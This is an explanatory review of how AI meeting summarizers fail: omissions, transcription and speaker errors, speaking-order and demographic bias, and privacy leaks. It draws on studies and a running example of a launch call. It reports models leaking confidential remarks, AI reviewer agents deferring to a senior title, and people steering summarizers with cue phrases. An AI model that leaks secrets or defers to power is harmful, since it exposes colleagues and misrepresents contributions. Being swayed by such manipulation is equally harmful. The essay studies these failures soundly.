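Koupaee and colleagues add an "ambiguous" label for a sentence that has more than one reasonable reading, given the source, when those readings lead to opposite verdicts on its faithfulness. Linguists annotated 770 sentences from summaries of city council meetings, and two experts made the final decisions, labeling 131 sentences (17%) ambiguous. Some depended on an unstated inference and some on words with several meanings. The largest group, at 34%, involved context, such as a correct statement that the summary took out of its original setting.

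The researchers also built a detector that uses debate to find ambiguous summary sentences. It tells half of a group of AI agents that the summary is faithful and the other half that it isn't, and has them argue for up to three rounds. If both sides produce sound arguments, another model can conclude that the sentence is ambiguous. The detector reached 71.4% balanced accuracy, against 59.3% for a model that had only the definitions of ambiguity. Debate also helped with ordinary faithfulness checks on the council meetings, raising balanced accuracy from 68.2% to 75.1%. But the agents flagged more summaries overall, including more that were faithful.

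Koupaee and colleagues recommend filtering out ambiguous sentences before comparing faithfulness checkers. This is fair, because a checker should not be penalized for a reasonable reading, and agreement with human annotators improved after the filtering. Si and colleagues used a cleaned version of their benchmark because earlier researchers had found 9.1% of the original examples ambiguous and another 6.6% mislabelled.

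Filtering makes less sense for checking a workplace summary. Priya might prefer the sentence "the team reviewed the timeline and agreed a new date". This could mean only that the team left the meeting with a new date, which is true, or that Tom and Lena both accepted the date, although Priya set it and they may not have said anything in favour of it. Someone who wants to avoid blame has a reason to like sentences that they can defend on one reading while most readers take the other. A better use of the label would be to have the software rewrite the sentence, here as "Priya set a new date".

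### Omission and invention

Older studies found that meeting summaries left things out more often than they invented facts, although invented facts get most of the attention. In *Your AI Meeting Summary Is Probably Missing Something*, Saunders (2026) reports that a 2024 annotation study by Kirstein and colleagues found information missing from 97% of one model's summaries in a sample of 35 meetings. Saunders warns against applying that number to current products.

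Most of the vocabulary for describing summary errors dates from the same period. *What's under the hood* (2024) distinguishes total omission, where a relevant point is absent, from insufficient detail, where the summary mentions the point but not the substance of the discussion. *What's Wrong?* (2024) added a category for irrelevant material, which the models of the time tended to include. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *Is my Meeting Summary Good?*, describe a set of 200 annotated summaries in which the annotators agreed about as well on omissions (0.832, where 1 is perfect agreement) as on inventions and distortions (0.820). People can evidently apply a definition of omission consistently, although they could all fail to notice that a summary omits something Ruth needs.

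More recent results are less one-sided. In DIAL-SUMMER, 73.4% of summaries missed at least one detail, and 70.3% contained a distortion or invention. But almost any summary will miss a detail, and only 29.7% failed the milder test of acknowledging every turn in the conversation. Whether omission was more common than distortion or invention therefore depends on which test a reader finds fairer.

Newer models also seem to leave out less. On the 22 company meetings in the Webex study, GPT-4.1-mini's summaries covered 83.8% of the key points and GPT-5.1's covered 95.7%. With about 36 key points per meeting, the number missing fell from roughly six to one or two. But these summaries were long, with about one claim for every key point. An employer that asks for a much shorter summary, such as five bullets, will get omissions however good the model is, because 36 points won't fit.

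Omission may no longer be the main failure of current summarizers, but there is still a good case for worrying about it more than other errors, because it is harder to notice. Saunders points out that proofreading a summary won't reveal a decision it leaves out. Ruth would probably ask about the launch if the summary said that Lena had cancelled it, but she would have no reason to ask about a failed test that the summary left out.

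More people may be ending up in Ruth's position. Saunders describes a randomized trial of Microsoft's AI assistant with 7,137 workers, run mostly by Microsoft researchers. Workers who had the tool were more likely to join meetings over five minutes late or leave over ten minutes early. They would then depend on the summary for the part they missed.

The summary may be especially likely to leave out what Lena said, since she spoke midway through the call. In DIAL-SUMMER, the turns that summaries missed came mostly from the middle of the conversation, while invented material tended to appear at the end of the summary. Those conversations had at most 20 turns, so the pattern may differ in a 40-minute meeting. Either way, an overall coverage score wouldn't show whose points were missing, which is one reason to score each speaker's contributions separately.

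### Errors from the recording

Checking claims against a transcript works only if the transcript is accurate. If Lena said "the test failed" and the software transcribed it as "the test passed", a summary that repeated the mistake would be rated fully faithful. Saunders describes a California case from April 2026 in which a federal judge refused to consider an Otter transcript of a meeting between lawyers because nobody had tried to show that it was accurate. Few employers require evidence of a transcript's accuracy before a summary based on it goes to a director.

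Speech recognition still makes many mistakes in difficult rooms. In NOTSOFAR-1, a research competition that used recordings of real office meetings, the winning system got about 22% of words wrong with a single recording device and about 11% with several microphones, according to Saunders. Recognition should be more accurate on a video call where each person has a headset than in a room where people share one laptop. Recognition models can also invent text during silence. Saunders cites 2024 work by Koenecke and colleagues, now somewhat old, which found more invented text in recordings with more non-speech. Meetings have plenty of silence, for example while someone looks for a slide, so a summary could attribute to someone a sentence that nobody said.

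Surprisingly few transcription errors seem to affect the summary. People repeat themselves in meetings, and a language model can often work out a garbled word from its context. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write a summary of about 200 words from each competing system's transcripts, then had GPT-4o score the summaries against the correct transcripts. The systems' error rates ranged from about 11% to 70%, yet most of the differences between their summary scores were too small to be meaningful. Deleting half the words at random did lower the scores.

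Wrong speaker labels can be hard to correct because the context often gives no clue to who said something. The researchers also took correct transcripts and assigned each utterance to a random speaker. This raised the error rate to 114%, which can exceed 100% because the measure counts a word under the wrong name as two errors. But the review describes a clear drop in summary quality only for transcripts with deleted words, not for those where only the speakers were shuffled.

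The judge probably paid little attention to names. The model was told to say who had said what, and almost every name in the transcript was unreliable, so it is hard to believe that the summaries were still accurate. The review concludes that summary scores are a poor way to test transcription. They also seem to be a poor way to find misattribution, which could matter more to Tom than any garbled word.

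Porada and colleagues simulated their meetings, so they knew who had said everything. With audio alone, Google's models got about 10% of words wrong, but they gave the same person the same name across meetings 27% of the time. Google's very low score for assigning tasks isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Google's models needed an exact match and OpenAI's could get partial credit. In the OpenAI results, the software called one employee "Bevan" when it had only the audio, "Devin" when it also had its own notes from earlier meetings, and correctly "Devon Ashby" only when it had the company's files. A model judge's general rating for faithfulness can miss such changes. Google's rating fell slightly when its models got more context, even though every exact measure improved.

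These errors would affect the people on the launch call unequally. If the software confused Tom's voice with Lena's, Lena could be given a task she never accepted, or Tom could get the credit for spotting the failed test. Priya could get such a mistake corrected more easily than either of them. Ruth would suffer the consequences of a bad decision without knowing where it came from. The software would probably mistranscribe someone far from the only microphone more often than the person sitting next to it. Accents and dialects are another likely source of unequal errors. Saunders mentions them but gives no figures.

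One solution is to let people correct the speaker labels during the meeting. The system in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (He, Guan and colleagues, 2025) shows a short running summary, so that nobody has to read the full transcript. If Rosa's point appears under Sara's name, anyone can say a wake word and point out the mistake aloud. A language model then finds the passage and changes the name, and the system can keep that audio as a new sample of Rosa's voice.

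On 16 recorded meetings, this method cut the speaker error rate from 22.05% to 10.43%. A separate step that splits passages where two people's words have run together lowered the rate to 17.33% without any corrections. The new voice samples helped more than the corrections because they prevented later mistakes. But a language model with access to the correct transcript stood in for the users, and it made about three corrections per speaker in each meeting. Real people would notice fewer errors, and some wouldn't report the ones they noticed.

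The researchers also tried a simpler version on themselves, with three team members holding three conversations. They made 13 corrections, of which the software detected nine, and the median correction took 18.5 seconds. A correction that long would be harder for Lena than for colleagues testing their own software, because she would have to interrupt a meeting that her manager was running and spend nearly as long claiming her remark about the test as she had spent making it. The software also often failed to recognize non-English names. People with such names might struggle to correct the record by voice, since a correction has to include the right speaker's name.

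## Whose contributions the summary keeps

Even if the software transcribes every word correctly and puts it under the right name, the summary can favor Priya over Tom or leave out Lena. This can happen in at least six ways. In every row of the table below, the transcript of the launch review more or less supports both versions.

| Choice | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | "Priya set a new date." | "Lena said that a test had failed, and Priya set a new date." |
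| Order | "Priya set a new date. Earlier, Lena said that a test had failed." | "Lena said that a test had failed. Priya then set a new date." |
| Length | "Tom commented on the old date." | "Tom said he had warned in March that the date was unrealistic and that Priya had overruled him." |
| Verb | "Tom complained about the old date." | "Tom raised a concern about the old date." |
| Naming | "Someone said that a test had failed." | "Lena said that a test had failed." |
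| Task | "Tom will deliver the fix." | "Priya assigned the fix to Tom." |

The summary's verbs affect how Tom comes across. "Complained" makes him sound like a nuisance, while "pointed out" implies that he was right. "Said" avoids both problems. "Tom will deliver the fix" sounds as if he volunteered.

Naming Lena gives her credit for noticing the problem but exposes her if Priya didn't want to hear about it. Sometimes the software can't name the right person. *Summaries, Highlights, and Action items* (2023), which describes a trial meeting recap system, warns that the transcript can give everyone in a shared conference room the same name. Lena's remark could then appear under the name of whoever connected the room to the call.

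A faithfulness check would pass nearly all of these sentences. A summary has inclusion bias when it systematically omits some speakers' or groups' contributions. Researchers have mostly studied this bias, probably because it is the easiest of the six to count.

### Scoring speakers one at a time

Some of the most detailed evidence on who gets left out comes from the European Parliament. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) used 1,242 speeches from 50 debates in 2005 and 2006, a period for which the Parliament published official translations. Five models each summarized every debate eight times, in four ways from the official English translation and in the same four ways from the original multilingual transcript, producing 2,000 summaries.

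The usual scores mostly don't account for who said what, so the researchers needed a new one. They illustrated the problem with an invented debate about office spending, in which John wants to spend more on doughnuts, Paul thinks that would waste money, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. The table gives the scores for four summaries of the debate. ROUGE-2 counts shared two-word sequences, and BERTScore compares meanings.

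| Summary | ROUGE-2 | BERTScore, whole summary | BERTScore, speaker by speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Swaps John's and Paul's opinions | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Omits Ringo | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Fair paraphrase | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Both of the usual scores rank the fair paraphrase last, below a summary that says John opposes the doughnuts. A company that chose its summarizer by these scores could end up with one that copies people's words and mixes up their opinions.

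The last column uses the new method. A separate model, Qwen3, receives only the finished summary and a speaker's name, and reconstructs that person's issues, position, arguments and proposals. BERTScore then compares the reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary swapped John and Paul, the reconstruction has John opposing the doughnuts and scores badly. Ringo gets zero if the summary left him out, because there is nothing to reconstruct. The debate's score is the average over its speeches.

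This puts the paraphrase, at 0.56, only slightly above both errors. It is closer to the swapped opinions (0.50) than to the faithful summary (0.77), so a low score might only mean that the model reworded a speech heavily. The method is therefore better for comparing groups of speakers over many debates than for judging how one summary treated one person. The reconstructions seem reliable, since three experts checked them for 30 speakers and judged them accurate 96% of the time.

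Two parts of BERTScore also help separate the kinds of unfairness. Recall measures how much of the original speech the reconstruction contains, so a group with low recall suffers from inclusion bias. Precision measures how much of what the summary attributes to a speaker is supported by the speech. Low precision suggests the summary misrepresents people, which the study calls hallucination bias.

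### Speaking order, language and party

Speaking order had the largest effect. The study's regression predicts a speaker's score from their place in the debate. Each cell below gives the scores that its published coefficients imply for speakers at the start, middle and end. "One step" means the model read the whole debate and wrote the summary directly.

| Model | One step | Two-level method |
|---|---|---|
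| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

In one step, the two Claude models favored people who spoke early, and the two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favored people who spoke late. The small models ignored many speakers in the middle. GPT-5 was much more even, although its scores also fell somewhat as the debate went on.

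The researchers tried telling the models to "give equal attention to all speakers", but the instruction had no significant effect on speaking-order bias in any of the five. GPT-5 seems to have done worse with it. The coefficients imply that the score for a speaker in the middle fell from 0.42 to 0.28, with similar drops at the start and end. Perhaps the model gave everyone a line and had no room left for what they had argued, but the researchers didn't test that explanation. An employer should not assume that telling a summarizer to be fair will make its summaries fair.

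The two-level method worked better. The model first summarizes each speech separately by filling in a fixed form with a headline, the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and a few quotations. It then writes four summaries covering all the speeches, one each for the issues, positions, arguments and proposals, and merges them into one. A speech from the middle of the debate can't get lost in the first step because the model reads it alone.

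This made the scores more even for all five models, but partly by lowering the scores of speakers who had done well before. With Claude Sonnet 4, scores rose by 0.09 for people who spoke in the middle and fell by 0.08 for those who spoke at the start. With Claude Haiku 4.5, early speakers' scores fell by much more than anyone else's rose. A reader who wants to know what happened in the debate might not consider that a success, even though it is more equal.

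The second level of the process was also necessary. When the researchers had Phi-4 summarize each speech and then merge the results directly, the predicted score was 0.55 for the last speaker and 0.08 for one in the middle, a worse bias than when it summarized in one step. Cunningham and colleagues also cite earlier work in which summarizing in stages helped with scientific papers but hurt in every other area tested. They suspect that the stages need to follow the structure of the material, so a workplace version would probably need its own form with spaces for decisions, risks and objections.

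Language had a smaller effect. Summaries represented speakers less accurately when their languages had fewer Wikipedia articles, the study's proxy for the amount of training data. This happened even when the model worked from the official English translations, and the two-level method mostly didn't fix it. The translations themselves may have caused some of the loss, because the Parliament often translated speeches through a third language. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had few speeches in the rarer languages and the scoring software works less well on them.

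The Claude models also represented left-of-centre parties more completely than others. Phi-4 did the same under the staged methods. Its one-step summaries had left out too many speakers for any difference between parties to be visible, and reducing that larger bias revealed this one. The favored parties' advantage came mainly from higher recall, meaning that the summaries included more of their speeches, not from fewer distortions.

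### From a parliament to a staff meeting

The parliamentary debates had about 25 speeches each, delivered one at a time by people named in the official record, while on the launch call four people interrupt one another and return to earlier points. Each speech also contains enough material to fill in a form, whereas Lena said one sentence.

A test that includes real meetings gives a different result on speaking order. *PoSum-Bench* (Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues, 2025) had ten small open models summarize 2,773 conversations, from short online exchanges to council meetings of about 10,000 words. It measured bias by where in the conversation the omitted sentences came from. In English, the size of the bias was 1.34 to 1.62 for short conversations, but at most 0.08 for medium ones and 0.03 for long ones. A 40-minute call would probably be closest to the medium group.

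This decline is not fully reassuring, because at least part of it comes from the measure. To test the measure, the researchers built deliberately biased summaries, including some that used only the first 15% of a conversation. These scored 1.48 for short conversations, 0.35 for medium ones and 0.14 for long ones, even though they ignored most of the conversation every time. Sun and colleagues also warn that the models may have covered long conversations so poorly that any preference was hard to see. Still, the models scored well below the deliberately biased summaries on longer conversations, which is some evidence that their bias was milder.

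*Not Lost After All* (Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the common view that models neglect the middle of a text, and argues that earlier studies relied heavily on matching words. The Parliament study is less open to that objection because it compared meanings. The evidence makes it plausible that Lena's remark is more likely to be left out because it came in the middle of the call, but a stronger model may show little of this effect. The bigger risks seem to be that she made the point only once and that the summary has to be short.

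The summary may leave Tom out because nobody else on the call makes his point. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested this problem with people's opinions on tariffs and on how AI changes their lives. When models summarized 1,000 opinions at a time, every model represented the views of people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else's. No summary can do justice to 1,000 separate opinions, but a summary of a four-person call has room for one dissenting sentence, so leaving Tom out would be harder to excuse.

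### Gender and race

The cleanest evidence of group bias comes from changing only a person's gender in a text. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) did this with care records for 617 older people in London. A model changed "Mrs Smith" to "Mr Smith", for example, and adjusted the pronouns to match. Four models then summarized both versions at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

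Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences, while Google's Gemma showed the most. In Rickman's working paper of the same title, Gemma's summaries used 15,065 words about physical health for the male versions and 14,391 for the female, a difference of about 5%. For mental health, the difference was about 8%. "Complex" appeared 167 times for men and 105 for women, often in the phrase "complex medical history". In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and the woman had "health complications".

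These differences came mostly from omission. Rickman searched the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases, out of about 1.6 million opportunities, in which a model had invented a diagnosis. Nearly every summary could therefore be accurate about diagnoses while the summaries as a whole made women seem less ill. Nobody could discover this from one woman's summary without seeing what the model wrote about an otherwise identical man.

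The pattern was less consistent for life stories. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), Subbiah, Mian and colleagues had three small open models summarize 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. The smaller Llama model's summaries stayed closer in meaning to the originals for white men's stories than for Black men's and women's stories. The larger Llama model's summaries were closer for white men's stories than for white women's. Qwen's summaries were least close for Black men's stories.

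The researchers also added a sentence stating the person's race and gender and checked whether this changed the values the models listed. All three models became less likely to list personal growth or self-awareness for Black men. The larger Llama model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Since the interviews hadn't changed, the added sentence must have caused these differences.

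Three psychology researchers then read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They rated the larger Llama model's summaries as more accurate for white people (3.33 out of 4) than for Black people (2.92), but also more accurate for women (3.54) than for men (2.71). They found gender stereotypes in 33% of that model's summaries of men and 8% of its summaries of women. Eight interviews is a very small sample, and Subbiah and colleagues say many of the statistically significant shifts in the main study were small.

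The two studies differ on whose summaries were worse. Gemma played down women's health, while the psychologists found more problems in the summaries of men. Llama 3 did well on the care notes, but two later Llama models showed group differences on the life stories. Neither result can be assumed to hold for meetings, where people speak for themselves and mostly about work. An employer would have to test the summarizer it uses on the kind of material it handles.

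### Job titles

The most relevant test for the launch review would be to change only the speakers' job titles in one transcript and compare the summaries. No published study appears to have done this. Researchers have tested how job titles affect language models in other tasks, and some of those results are worrying.

*EAIR* (2026) had AI agents review a conclusion reported by another agent. The conclusion was always wrong and worded the same way, but the reporting agent was a vice-president of engineering, a senior lawyer, an intern or had no title. Across 480 trials with ten models, the reviewers opened 140 records of evidence when the vice-president reported the conclusion and between 178 and 182 in each of the other conditions. Most of the drop was in how often they opened the one record that would have settled the matter.

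The vice-president in this test controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings, while the lawyer had prestige but no such power. Since only the vice-president received less scrutiny, power over the reviewer may matter more than prestige. Priya has that kind of power over Tom, but not obviously over a summarizer. The reviewers were also deciding how much to investigate, whereas a summarizer usually has only the transcript to examine.

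Other tests suggest that the effect depends on the model. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), AI agents tried to persuade one another, and higher status gave a persuader more of an advantage with small models than with large ones such as GPT-5, though all of them showed traces of the bias. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) argues that a job title does more than add credibility when a model has to judge between people's competing claims. This would matter if Priya and Tom disagreed about what happened in March and the software had to describe both accounts.

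A summary could also favor managers even if the software has no information about job titles. Read AI, which sells a notetaker, analyzed 159,870 meetings for its *Power Dynamics in Meetings Report 2026* (2026) and reports that senior leaders often speak first and dominate the talking time, while junior employees hold back. A vendor has an interest in describing problems that its product might solve, but this finding would surprise few people who have worked in an office. If a model favors early speakers, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the Parliament study, it will tend to favor managers too. Removing job titles from the software's input would be easy, but it wouldn't fix this.

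### Speaking for the summarizer

People can also change how they talk to get more of what they say into the summary. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, call this "AI summarization optimization", by analogy with the methods that websites use to rank higher in search results. They describe several techniques:

- **Cue phrases.** Tom could say "key takeaway" before his account of March, since many summaries have a section with a similar heading.
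- **Repetition.** Lena could mention the failed test three times, in short and clear sentences.
- **Timing.** Priya could make her main point at the start of the call or when the team moves to a new topic.
- **Contrast.** Priya could say, "What matters is the new date, not how we missed the old one."

Evron and Schneier make a reasonable argument, but they did not measure how often people do this or how much it changes a summary. They write that research confirms the effect, but the research they describe is indirect. It found that models give too much weight to sentences that sound like summaries, to the beginnings of news articles, and to the start or end of a transcript. They also cite work showing that models can't reliably tell instructions from ordinary content. Cue phrases therefore probably work to some extent, but the evidence doesn't support putting a number on the effect. The evidence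 on timing is weaker still, because the effect of speaking order varied so much by model in the Parliament study.

Stéphane Bortzmeyer raised a good objection in a comment on Schneier and Evron's essay *AI Summarization Optimization* (2025) on Schneier's blog. Even before AI, some speakers kept their points short and repeated them to help human listeners remember. If Lena says "one important risk is that a test failed", she makes her point clearer to everyone, which is hard to call manipulation. Priya's contrast is more troubling because she uses it to try to keep Tom's point out of the record without answering it.

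Evron and Schneier think that articulate people will gain an advantage over wise ones. The person running the meeting probably gains too. Priya opens the call and decides when to change the subject, so she gets most of the best moments to speak. She can also say "action item" without sounding odd, whereas colleagues might wonder why Lena was announcing key takeaways. But a cue phrase takes little effort and requires no authority. Someone who speaks once in 40 minutes may benefit more from it than someone whose points will be in the summary anyway. That advantage would shrink if everyone learned to use cue phrases.

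Some of the defenses they list could make the summary less fair. Discounting cue phrases and repetition seems mostly harmless, though people sometimes repeat themselves because nobody listened the first time. But they also suggest weighting what people say by their role, which would give Priya's words priority over Lena's. Another suggestion, "favoring consensus over fervor", would count against Tom, the only person on the call to bring up the March warning. An employer that uses these defenses to prevent manipulation could do more harm than its staff would by using a few cue phrases.

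### Whether equal space is fair

If some people get too little of the summary, one possible remedy is to give everyone the same amount. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) defines equal representation as including the same number of pieces of text from each group. Proportional representation instead gives each group the same share of the summary as it had of the original. Both ideas come mostly from work on tweets and reviews, and *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) takes no position on which is better. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) lets users define their own ideal shares, but uses proportional ones in its experiments on the grounds that a summary should follow the distribution of the source.

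Neither works well for the launch review. Suppose Priya speaks for 24 of the 40 minutes, Tom for 10, Omar for almost six and Lena for five seconds. A 300-word summary proportional to speaking time would give Priya 180 words, Tom 75, Omar about 44 and Lena less than one. It would reproduce any imbalance in the meeting, including any that arose because people were afraid to interrupt their manager.

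If everyone got equal space, the software would have to fill 68 of Lena's 75 words with padding or invention, since "Lena said that a test had failed" takes only seven. It would also have to fit Priya's new date and every task into the same space. Equal space also rewards people for attending a meeting where they have nothing to add.

A better approach is to measure how much of each person's contribution the summary keeps. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) proposes basing fairness on coverage instead of proportional shares. A simple version for meetings would calculate the share of each person's key points that appears in the summary. Suppose Priya stated the delay, the new date and Tom's task. Draft A, the short version without Tom's account or the failed test, then covers all three of her points but neither of Tom's two nor Lena's one. The overall coverage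 of 50% doesn't show that every point in the draft came from Priya, the manager.

This measure has its own problems. Lena made one point, so her coverage can only be 0% or 100%, and it would take many meetings to tell whether the software treats her unfairly or she was just unlucky. Someone who makes ten trivial remarks also shouldn't be entitled to have them all in the summary.

Relevance to the decision therefore has to come first, and expertise can make a remark more relevant. If Lena ran the test herself, her report of the result deserves more weight than a guess from Priya. But the software needs to infer Lena's expertise from what she did, because inferring it from job titles would reward seniority again. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that models' answers to scientific, legal and medical questions were swayed by how expert an endorser seemed to be.

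Equality is still a useful check on those judgements. The software should treat the same remark the same way whoever makes it, and an employer can test this by swapping the speakers' names or titles. Tom's account of March is the harder case, because Priya could sincerely believe it has no bearing on the new date. It would help to imagine that Priya had warned about the old date and Ruth had overruled her. If the software would have included that in the summary, it should include Tom's account too.

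## Off-the-record remarks

Tom and Lena want the summary to include more of what they said, but Omar wants it to omit his possible medical leave, which he asked the colleagues already on the call to keep to themselves. An off-the-record remark is one made on the stated or understood condition that nobody will record it or pass it on. Omar asked for privacy explicitly, but many speakers don't, and some only want it after they have spoken.

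### Requests, assumptions and second thoughts

Explicit requests for secrecy, like Omar's, are the easiest for software to handle because they appear in the transcript. They can still be vague. "This stays between us" clearly excludes Ruth, who wasn't on the call, but it may or may not exclude a colleague who joined in time to hear the end.

Other remarks are understood to be confidential without anyone saying so. If Lena apologized for being slow and explained that her father was in hospital, she wouldn't need to ask anyone to keep that out of the minutes. The software would have to infer that she wanted it left out from the subject and from how people usually behave at work.

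People also speak more freely before a meeting starts and after it seems to be over. In the cases Fortune reported, assistants stayed on a call and emailed the gossip to the whole team. Joe Lazzarotti, a lawyer at Jackson Lewis who advises companies on such mishaps, told the magazine that they create "some of the most excruciating problems". The article names no companies and relies on this one lawyer, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

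The timing of a remark alone is a poor test of whether it is private. Tom might mention in the first two minutes of a call that a supplier has postponed a delivery, and Ruth would need to know that.

A speaker may also withdraw a remark. If Tom said he warned Priya in March and then corrected himself to April, the summary should just use April. The decision is harder if he said "forget I mentioned it" after seeing Priya's reaction, because his account may still be true and relevant. Priya has already heard it, so withdrawing it can only limit who else finds out. A reasonable rule would let people withdraw a remark until the group has relied on it for a decision. Under that rule, Lena couldn't withdraw what she said about the failed test once Priya had set a new date because of it.

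### Contextual integrity and Omar's leave

The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum developed contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2023) lists the five parameters the theory uses to describe a flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what condition the sender passes it on. The table compares what Omar did with what a careless summary would do.

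| Parameter | Omar's remark | A summary that mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Omar | Omar |
| Sender | Omar | The summarizer |
| Recipient | The colleagues already on the call | Everyone who gets the summary, including Priya and Ruth |
| Type of information | Possible medical leave | Possible medical leave |
| Condition of transfer | They tell nobody else | None |

The information is identical in both columns, so a filter that looked only for sensitive topics would miss what went wrong. Omar could tell the HR department the same thing tomorrow without a breach of privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues note, following Nissenbaum, that people who call something secret usually mean secret from certain people.

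Under the theory, the employer also can't justify using the remark just by showing that its software recorded it lawfully. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which studies how AI agents pass data to outside tools, points out that access to information doesn't justify every later use. For example, a customer's postal address belongs in a delivery order but not in a question to product support.

Sharing the practical consequence of a private fact, but not the fact itself, can sometimes solve the problem. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) presents a test for AI agents shared by a whole team, and labels each fact by whether the task needs it and who may see it. In one example, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. With Omar's permission, the summary could likewise say that he may be away without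 saying why. Leaving out the reason works better for an hour's absence than for a three-month one, because a long absence has few common explanations.

A weakness of contextual integrity is that it depends on norms people disagree about. Priya could say that on her team, people tell the manager about a likely absence before she plans around them. Even in PiSAs' tidy scenarios, human annotators agreed only 80.6% of the time with the benchmark's labels on who may see a fact. Omar's case is easier than most because he stated the condition himself.

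### The 2023 test of meeting summaries

Mireshghallah and colleagues also ran the best-known test of whether a summarizer reveals secrets, as part of a benchmark called ConfAIde. They used GPT-4 to write 20 meeting transcripts, one for each combination of five secrets and four public facts. In each, three people discuss a secret about a colleague, such as a health problem or a surprise party, and make clear that the colleague mustn't find out. They also mention something everyone needs to know, such as a deadline. The colleague and one other person then join, and nobody repeats the secret or the public fact.

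Each model summarized every transcript ten times for all attendees, including those who arrived late. A good summary would include the public fact but not the secret. The researchers also tested a prompt that told the models to work step by step.

| Result | GPT-4 | GPT-4, step by step | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked the secret | 39% | 40% | 57% | 61% |
| Omitted the public fact | 10% | 21% | 27% | 39% |
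| Did either | 42% | 52% | 74% | 83% |

Step-by-step reasoning didn't help, and it made both models omit the public fact more often. The models were also less reliable from one run to the next than the averages suggest. GPT-4 leaked the secret at least once in ten tries for 80% of the transcripts, so one summary without the secret gave little assurance that the next would also omit it.

The real leak rates were probably higher, because the scoring counted a leak only if the summary contained the exact words of the secret. The researchers read all 200 of GPT-4's outputs on a related task, in which it wrote action items for the colleague, and found 16 leaks that the scoring had missed. In one, the secret was a "move to VISTA" and the model wrote about a "transition to the VISTA project". Exact matching could also overstate omissions, since it would count a reworded deadline as missing.

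GPT-4 was particularly bad at keeping surprises secret, and some of its action items told people to attend their own surprise parties. The models revealed health problems less often.

### What newer models do better

Good models had almost solved this task by 2025. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Models*, reran the summaries on later models and counted the share that kept the secret and included the key details. GPT-4.1 succeeded 99.5% of the time, o1 98% and o3 91%. GPT-4o scored only 57.5%, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023. The ConfAIde transcripts are a few years old, so some newer models may have seen them in training, but that is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

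The prompt also affects what a summary leaks and omits. In *1-2-3 Check*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the same kind of meeting with a different prompt, and it leaked the secret in 23% of summaries and omitted the public fact in 12%. A prompt that told it to list the events, check them for private information and then write the summary cut leaks to 2% but raised omissions to 32.5%. Omar would prefer that prompt, but with it Ruth might never hear about the failed test.

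ConfAIde tests explicit requests for secrecy. Newer benchmarks mostly test whether a model can work out what to hold back, and models do much worse on them. In *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), AI agents searched simulated emails, chats and meeting transcripts and then wrote to someone on a user's behalf. Each task involved four items that the recipient needed and four that, by workplace norms, the recipient shouldn't see. GPT-4.1, which did almost perfectly on the ConfAIde meetings, disclosed at least one sensitive item in 26% of these tasks. Across nine models, the rate ranged from 16% for DeepSeek-R1 to 51% for Grok-3, but DeepSeek-R1 passed on only about half of what the recipient needed.

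All nine models disclosed sensitive items more often in messages to superiors than in messages to subordinates. For GPT-5, the rates were 36% and 24%. The figures for any one model are rough because they come from only about 25 tasks in each direction. But the pattern across all nine is bad for Omar, because the launch summary goes up to Ruth.

Writing for a group adds to the difficulty. In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) put an assistant into 562 simulated workplace group chats. It answered questions for one employee and had notes containing their private information. GPT-5.5 leaked some of it in 49% of its answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39%. The strictest privacy instruction they tried cut both rates to about 9%, but it also reduced the share of useful answers from 82% to 66% for GPT-5.5 and from 75% to 66% for Gemini.

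In another comparison, the researchers told the model who should not learn the secret. GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14% of answers to one person and 27% of answers to a group. The leading models sometimes leaked a secret in chats where they could correctly say who knew it and whether it was suitable for the group. Smaller models leaked more often, and Qwen3 8B did so in 69% of answers. An employer that runs a small model on its own computers to keep its data from a vendor may therefore reveal more secrets to its own staff.

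CI-Work and MuPPET test assistants that write messages, so their rates don't apply directly to summaries. Together with the ConfAIde reruns, their results suggest that a good current summarizer would probably respect Omar's request but could easily repeat what Lena said about her father.

### Why a gap can give the secret away

Removing a secret can draw attention to it. If the summary says "Omar asked for a remark to be removed", Priya learns that he said something before she arrived that he doesn't want her to know.

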